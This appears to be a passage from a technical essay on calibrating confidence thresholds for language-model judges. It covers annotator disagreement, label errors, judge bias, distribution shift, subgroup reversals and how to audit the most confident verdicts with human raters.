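The result supports the claim that the cascade tends to accept items on which people agree. Simple surface features don't seem to explain the difference, since the two groups had similar length ratios and similar overlap in wording between the responses. But an average over all accepted items is little guide to human agreement on the items with the highest confidence. If the cascade accepted 200 items, human agreement could be 0.75 on the 20 with the highest confidence and 0.919 on the other 180, and the average would still be 0.902.

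Annotators can also agree with one another while disagreeing with the judge. If all five annotators prefer the short answer and the judge confidently picks the long one, the item raises the accepted group's average agreement among annotators.

The figure of 0.902 is also the highest agreement any judge could reach with a randomly chosen annotator on the accepted items, because no verdict can match more annotators than the majority choice does. The target was 90%, and ChatArena has only one label per item. If the people who supplied those labels were as divided as the recruited annotators, the cascade could reach its target only by choosing the majority verdict almost every time.

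### Whether models can tell when people will differ

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found a similar pattern in text classification. They took a yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and coded 100 texts per study themselves, following written rules and without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models coded the same texts. In the seven studies where the human coding was more reliable, the models matched a given coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they didn't.

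The models also disagreed more with one another on the texts where the coders disagreed. On a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split), the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 where the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) similarly reports that models were less certain on questions about court opinions when three annotators agreed less.

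These are differences between group averages. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of predicting what share of people would choose a label for each item. If p is that share, the variance of the human labels is p(1 − p), which is largest for an even split. Ni and colleagues correlated this variance with the variance implied by the model's prediction.

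One of their five datasets, HelpSteer2, contains people's preferences between chatbot responses. When the prompt contained no examples, the correlation on this dataset averaged 0.14 for models that answered directly and 0.18 for the same models when they wrote out their reasoning first. Small models that the researchers fine-tuned on human labels did worse, at 0.02 or below. Correlations this weak can occur alongside a clear difference between group averages, but they are too weak for an evaluator to tell which of the comparisons she has accepted are contested.

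Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, had particular trouble predicting how annotators would split when people were most divided. On items where at least a third of the annotators held the minority view, they predicted the split better than comparable models trained on human feedback in only 18% of comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models mostly assumed everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the models trained on human feedback considered people's different backgrounds. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, so newer ones may behave differently.

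This finding is compatible with evidence that reasoning improves calibration. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with the 60/40 case. A model that picks the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error against that label, but its confidence doesn't reflect the 40% of people who disagree. A reasoning model's confidence scores could therefore rank items correctly by the risk of disagreeing with the majority label but incorrectly by the risk of disagreeing with a single rater.

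Examples in the prompt didn't reliably help either. On HelpSteer2, five labelled examples made predictions of how annotators would split less accurate in every comparison, although Jung and colleagues found that prompts with examples produced confidence scores that ranked verdicts better. The two results concern different tasks, and a judge can improve at predicting the majority's choice without improving at predicting the size of the majority.

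Later findings are also mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes recent work as showing that the label distributions of models and people partly align, and that the alignment varies by model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) concludes that models capture the labels for emotions but not the uncertainty.

### Confident disagreements in which the label was wrong

Some labels are mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They averaged the probabilities from four language models, each with four prompts, and used the average for the chosen label as the confidence score. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The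 dataset's label was "inconsistent", but the models chose "consistent" with a confidence of 0.98, and experts agreed with the models.

The experts were two of the paper's authors. They relabelled the items on which the models and the original label differed, without seeing either answer, and then discussed their disagreements. Judging from the rates reported for the four datasets, they sided with the models about 46% of the time. This share rose with the models' confidence and was over two thirds when confidence exceeded 95%. The original labels proved wrong on 6% to 21% of the sampled items, depending on the dataset.

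Nahum and colleagues found the same trend without relying on their own labels, using SummEval, a set of summaries that other experts and crowd workers had already rated from 1 to 5. Where the models and the crowd differed by more than one point, the expert rating was more often closer to the models' rating than to the crowd's, and this tendency grew with the models' confidence.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed apparent model errors and found that annotators had made the mistake in 10 of 35 cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of 31 for its GPT-4o. Most of the remaining cases were real model errors.

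A reversal in the top confidence band can remain even if many of the disagreements there are label errors. In the four-band example, 24 of the 150 verdicts with confidence above 0.97 differ from the label. If 16 of those labels were wrong, the risk would fall from 16% to 5.3%. But the band below would have some wrong labels too. If 6 of its 15 disagreements were label errors, its risk would fall from 6% to 3.6%, which is still lower than the top band's.

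### A better judge or a biased one

Suppose each comparison has a correct answer. At a given confidence, let j be the judge's error rate and h the raters' error rate, and suppose that their mistakes are independent. On a two-way choice, the verdict and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured disagreement rate is

$$d = j(1-h) + h(1-j) = h + (1-2h)\,j$$

If raters make mistakes equally often at every confidence level, and less than half the time, the disagreement rate d falls whenever the judge's error rate j falls. Such mistakes flatten the curve but can't reverse it. The curve can reverse without the judge getting worse only if raters err more often on the items where the judge is most confident.

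This could happen if the judge spots a small factual error that a hurried rater misses. Even careful readers miss such errors. When the two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study discussed their disagreements, 69% of the label changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", where one expert had found a problem that the other had overlooked.

The table gives two explanations for the reversal in the four-band example.

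| Confidence | Judge's error rate | Raters' error rate | Measured disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.97 | 4% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Above 0.97, judge better than raters | 2% | 15% | 16.4% |
| Above 0.97, judge biased | 15% | 2% | 16.4% |

Swapping the two error rates in the formula does not change the disagreement rate. A higher threshold makes the accepted verdicts more accurate if the judge is better than the raters, but less accurate if the judge has a bias that it applies with high confidence. In both cases, the evaluator sees disagreement rise from about 6% to 16%.

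Asking more language models is unlikely to tell her which case she is in. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 highly confident errors from each of two specialised judges, counting any departure from the label as an error. The median verdict of three language models matched the first judge's answer on 82 of its 84 errors and the second judge's on 73 of 84. One would expect this agreement if many of the labels were wrong, but also if all the judges shared a bias, a situation Ba and colleagues call correlation collapse.

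### What relabelling can settle

When a question has a checkable answer, careful relabelling can show whether the rater or the judge was wrong. It has to include items on which the rater and the judge agreed. If the evaluator rechecks only the disagreements, she never finds the items on which both were wrong, so the measured risk can only fall. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so their corrected accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. The study of argument classification warns about the same problem.

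*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a better design. It started with 990 benchmark items and two judges, GPT-6 Astra and JEV. People relabelled every item that at least one judge had got wrong, plus a control sample that both had got right, without seeing the original labels. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for judge models, the two judges disagreed on 69 of the relabelled items. People sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of them and with JEV on one. However, a language model also labelled the items, and a second person was brought in only when the model and the first person disagreed. Mistakes that both made could therefore remain.

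For matters of taste, relabelling only the items where the judge and the human disagree can lower the measured risk even if nobody made a mistake. Take 100 items, for each of which 60% of people prefer A and the judge picks A. With one rater per item, about 40 labels will be B. If a new rater relabels those 40, about 24 will switch to A, and the measured risk will fall from about 40% to about 16%. If new raters relabel all 100 items, the risk will stay at about 40%.

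*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what an annotator believes the right label to be from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. An evaluator can partly tell these apart by asking the same people twice. If an annotator changes her label, at least one of her two labels was unreliable. If two annotators disagree and each repeats the same label, they probably hold different views, and adding a third annotator can only show which view is more common. Annotators who repeat their labels may also share the judge's bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

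### Whether human agreement is the right target

Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, which makes sense if the question is which chatbot answer people prefer. A judge that departs from people's preferences because it has more information is no longer measuring what they prefer. Human labels also provide a check that doesn't come from another language model, which matters when models share biases.

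Nakamura and colleagues argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the seven studies that were more reliable, agreement among the human coders averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. For one of the other studies, the researchers rewrote the coding rules with clearer definitions, and human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the stronger models reached 0.54 or more under the new rules, although two of the weaker ones got worse.

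The rewritten rules are good evidence that unclear instructions caused much of the disagreement, but the equal agreement rates are weaker evidence that the models should be given equal authority. Two coders can agree because they misread a text in the same way, and the models could share that misreading. The human coders also had no training on the tasks, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more often. Their tasks came with written rules, whereas someone asked to pick the better answer usually has to decide how much accuracy, tone and length should count.

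A model's confidence can also be compared with the whole distribution of human labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares panels of judge models with the distribution in ChaosNLI, a dataset with many human labels per item. By this measure, a judge that gives A a probability of 0.99 when only 60% of annotators chose A is badly wrong, even though it picks the majority answer.

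Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when an item has no single defensible label. They count every ambiguous item as an agreement for the lower limit and as a disagreement for the upper limit. An evaluator could apply this to the 400 verdicts above 0.9 in the four-band example, 39 of which differ from the label. Suppose reviewers find 60 of the 400 items ambiguous, including 25 of the 39 disagreements. If the other labels are correct, the risk is between 3.5% (14 of 400) and 18.5% (74 of 400). The single figure of 9.75% meets a target of 10%, but the range includes values above and below 10%, so she can't tell whether the accepted verdicts meet it. Giving the raters clearer instructions could narrow the range, but she would then need new calibration labels, because raters gave the old ones under less precise instructions.

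## Changed data, subgroups and deployed use

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators usually calibrate a threshold once and keep using it for new models, topics and users. The guarantee covers only items from the same population as the calibration set. On other items, the risk of disagreement above the threshold can be higher, and the order of the scores can be different.

### Answers from unseen models

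The most common change is a new model to evaluate. Jung and colleagues tested this case on ChatArena. They randomly split the comparisons into two sets that shared no evaluated models, then calibrated their cascade on one set and tested it on the other. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
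| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The success rate never fell below 90.7%, but the change reduced coverage somewhat. At the 85% target, the cascade accepted 55.4% of items, compared with 63.2% in the main experiment. At the 70% target it accepted every item, so that result doesn't test the threshold.

This is a mild change. The prompts came from the same platform, the human labels came from the same source, and the judges stayed the same. Because the division was random, neither set should contain systematically newer or stronger chatbots. Next year's chatbots, however, could all differ in the same direction from those in the calibration set, for example by writing longer answers. As in the earlier ChatArena results, average agreement at the 90% target is lower than one would expect from the success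 rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines a related shortcut, in which some evaluators measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the accuracy estimates of several models. This works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model, and a threshold relies on a similar kind of stability. Even moderate differences in those rates distorted the accuracy estimates, and distorted comparisons between models more severely.

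A new judge is easier to deal with than a new evaluated model. The human labels are attached to the items, so the evaluator can run the new judge on the old calibration set and choose a new threshold without collecting more labels. She can do the same after changing the judge's prompt.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* tested changed evidence by repeating its web searches about three months later for 2,000 questions from each of two datasets. Many of the top three results were different. With the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed below the target at every level tested, and coverage changed by at most 6 points. But the questions, answers and judge stayed the same, and an average over 100 splits doesn't show how often a single split exceeded the target.

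### New domains

A new kind of task is a larger change. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 judge models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight English-language tasks that included mathematics, summaries and code. Most labels came from automatic rules, such as unit tests for code, and none came from human raters.

Rescaling a judge's scores can make them less accurate when the rescaling was fitted on a different task. For the eight main judges, Platt scaling did so in 34% of such transfers, and temperature scaling, which adjusts one parameter instead of two, did so in 13%.

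Rescaling can also change which items pass a fixed threshold. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted every item with a score of at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks reduced the share of items accepted from 74% to 37%. An evaluator who reuses a threshold therefore has to keep the exact score scale it was set on.

The experiment gives little evidence on whether the order itself changed. The AUROC differed between the two tasks by 0.117 on average, but each task has only 40 items. With so few items, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.10 if half the answers were correct and the true AUROC were the same everywhere.

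Afrin and Shihab also construct a case in which the order reverses without the usual warning signs. A judge gives half of all answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In the old domain, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct. In the new domain, these percentages are swapped. The distribution of scores and the overall share of correct answers, 50%, are the same in both domains. But someone who accepts only the high-scoring answers gets 25% errors in the old domain and 75% in the new one.

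An evaluator can't rule this out with only labels from the old domain and unlabelled items from the new one. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, any method restricted to such data can be badly wrong about the new domain. The evaluator needs some human labels from the new domain, and she has to group them by the model's confidence, because overall accuracy would look normal.

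### A pooled order can hide a reversed one

Confidence can also rank examples correctly across a whole dataset but wrongly within part of it. The idea comes from *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which studied image and text classifiers.

They give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is half the log-odds of the predicted class, so a probability of 0.5 corresponds to zero. A threshold τ keeps the correct predictions with a margin of at least τ and the wrong ones with a margin of −τ or less. If F is the cumulative distribution of the margins, the accuracy among accepted predictions is

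$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the classifier is right at least half the time without a threshold, and never increases accuracy if it is right less than half the time. The proof assumes a symmetric distribution that is left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave up to the mean. Normal and uniform distributions meet both conditions.

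The normal distribution shows why. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, the odds that a prediction with confidence τ is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \tau)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \tau)} = e^{2\mu\tau/\sigma^2}$$

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the odds of being right are 2.7 to 1 at τ = 1 and 7.4 to 1 at τ = 2. For a group with μ = −0.5 and the same σ, these are the odds of being wrong. Most predictions in that group are wrong, and the most confident ones are wrong most often.

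Jones and colleagues measured this on five datasets in which classifiers are known to use misleading shortcuts. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Treated patients often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. Each group was a combination of the correct label and the misleading feature, such as patients with fluid and no tube.

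Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group did not always rise. On CelebA, where the task is recognising hair colour in photos, the classifier was right on less than half of the worst group, and its accuracy there fell as the threshold rose. On three other datasets, including the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

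A judge model that is wrong on most items of a recognisable kind should be easy to catch, because an evaluator with labels could reverse its verdicts on those items. The groups in these experiments were harder to catch because they depend on the correct label, which nobody knows for a new item. A group also doesn't have to be mostly wrong for accuracy to fall as the threshold increases. On two of the datasets with mixed results, the classifier was right on more than half of the worst group, but accuracy there rose and then fell. The margins in both groups were skewed towards confident errors.

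### Two groups in one calibration set

Suppose a judge model strongly favours long answers, and an evaluator calibrates it on 1,000 comparisons. In 100 of them, one answer is much longer than the other. The table shows how many times the judge disagrees with the human label.

| Confidence | Similar lengths | One answer much longer | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 90 of 300 (30%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 102 of 330 (31%) |
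| 0.7 to 0.9 | 36 of 300 (12%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 51 of 330 (15%) |
| 0.9 and above | 9 of 300 (3%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 37 of 340 (11%) |

Across all comparisons, risk falls as confidence rises. At a target risk of 15% and an error level of 0.1, a confidence threshold of 0.9 passes, with an upper bound of 13.4% on the risk. But in the group with unequal lengths, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the risk from 55% to 70%.

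Suppose the evaluator uses the same threshold on a new batch in which 40% of comparisons have unequal lengths, perhaps because a new chatbot writes long answers. The judge behaves as before within each group, but the risk above 0.9 is now 32.8%, more than twice the target. Pooled across both groups, the higher threshold now gives the higher risk, since a threshold of 0.7 would give 29.7%. Even if the share of unequal comparisons only doubled to 20%, the risk above 0.9 would be 18.5%.

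*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions. After the mix of groups shifted, a single threshold for all questions exceeded the risk limit in up to 47% of trials.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each group, with groups arranged in a tree, for example by subject and then by difficulty. If a question doesn't pass the threshold of its smallest group, the method uses the threshold of the larger group that contains it. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the two more accurate models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold.

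Separate thresholds need more labels because the groups split the error level δ between them. With five groups and α = δ = 0.1, each group needs 38 accepted calibration items with no errors, compared with 22 for a single threshold. Salem and colleagues choose the most permissive threshold that passes, even if a stricter one failed, so their proof doesn't fully cover the search. The evaluator also has to know which groups matter, because sorting the comparisons in the two-group example by topic instead of length might reveal nothing.

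### Splitting rating work between people and a model

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that used a confidence threshold to divide rating work between a model and people. The task was to judge whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were accurate. The model searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating. If the confidence was above 0.62, the verdict stood. Otherwise, people rated the sentence.

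The test set had 1,918 sentences, each with a reference label from high-quality human raters. The model alone was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority vote of ordinary raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences at or below the threshold, the model was right on 60.5% and the raters on 71.3%. Using the raters' labels for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the model's search results and selected quotations.

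Because every sentence had a reference label, Jain and colleagues could check the verdicts that no ordinary rater would have seen. In their plot, accuracy rose with confidence across the bands, with no sign of a reversal. Judging by the overall figures, the model was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept. The best version was 91.3% accurate, and about 125 of its roughly 168 remaining errors were in verdicts that the model had made alone, so better human raters could not have removed them.

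The results also depend on the raters. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, their individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the search results and quotations no longer helped them significantly. A threshold that divides the work well for a group of raters may therefore be wrong for the same group a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed. Jain and colleagues also chose 0.62 on the same sentences they used to report accuracy, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new sentences.

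The experiment covers one task at a few points in time, so it can't show whether the order would hold in continuous use. Nor does it settle whether companies that use such thresholds in their products check the most confident decisions. What a reversal would do there depends on what the score decides:

- In content moderation, a threshold could decide which posts the system removes without human review. Users may appeal against wrong removals, but a harmful post that the system confidently leaves up produces no appeal.
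- In data labelling, it could decide which labels enter a dataset unseen. A confident mistake then becomes part of the reference that later models have to match.
- In filtering preference data, it could decide which comparisons to use for training another model. In the two-group example, a filter at 0.9 keeps 37 wrong labels, and 28 of them come from comparisons with unequal lengths. If those 28 all favour the longer answer, the new model learns the judge's bias.

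In each case, people look mainly at the uncertain items, so their work produces almost no information about the most confident ones.

### Checking the most confident verdicts

An evaluator can get that information from an audit in which human raters judge a random sample of the model's most confident verdicts. She first defines the top band, such as the most confident 5% of items or everything above the new threshold she is considering, and then samples only from that band. If she sampled from all items instead, only about 10 in a sample of 200 would come from the top 5%.

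Suppose she wants to know whether the risk in the top band is 5% or 10%. If p₀ and p₁ are these two rates, and she accepts a 10% chance of error in each direction, the usual approximation for the sample size is

$$n = \left( \frac{1.28\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2 \approx 176$$

The number of disagreements has to be a whole number, so a slightly larger sample is safer. With 200 items, she can raise an alarm at 15 or more disagreements. She would then raise it in 7.8% of samples if the true risk is 5%, and fail to raise it in 9.3% if the true risk is 10%. At the labelling rates quoted at the start, 200 comparisons take about ten hours and cost about 350 dollars.

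This shows her whether the top band is too risky, but not whether it now has a higher disagreement rate than the band below. To check that, she also needs a random sample from the lower band. Distinguishing a 10% disagreement rate in the top band from 5% in the lower one, with the same error rates for the test, takes about 360 items from each band.

Afrin and Shihab tested a different kind of audit, which compares average scores with average accuracy in two domains. Even with 1,024 labels from each domain, it detected only 13% of the bad transfers. It could never detect their reversed example, because all the averages in that example are equal.

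The raters shouldn't see the judge's verdict or its confidence. When Jain and colleagues showed raters the model's verdict together with its confidence or reasoning, the raters made more mistakes on sentences the model had got wrong. In an audit, those mistakes would hide the errors the evaluator is looking for.

Label quality matters even more in the top band. On the sentences that Jain and colleagues' model kept, the majority vote of the unassisted raters was wrong about 18% of the time. If such raters make mistakes independently of the judge, a judge with 5% errors would disagree with them on 21.2% of items and a judge with 10% errors on 24.4%. Telling these two judges apart takes about 1,100 items instead of 176. For factual questions, a few hundred careful labels are therefore more useful than a larger number of quick ones. For preferences, the evaluator should use the same number of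 raters per item as in the calibration set, because the measured risk depends on that number.

She should also read the disagreements, not just count them. In the original mix of the two-group example, a sample of 200 items from the top band would contain about 22 disagreements. Around 16 of them would involve answers of unequal length, although such comparisons make up only 12% of the band. She would see from a pattern that strong which group to examine next, even if she had not thought to divide the data by length.

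Each audit covers one period. If she repeats it monthly with the same rule and the true risk stays at 5%, she has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking a second sample of 200 after each alarm would rule out most false alarms before she changes the threshold.
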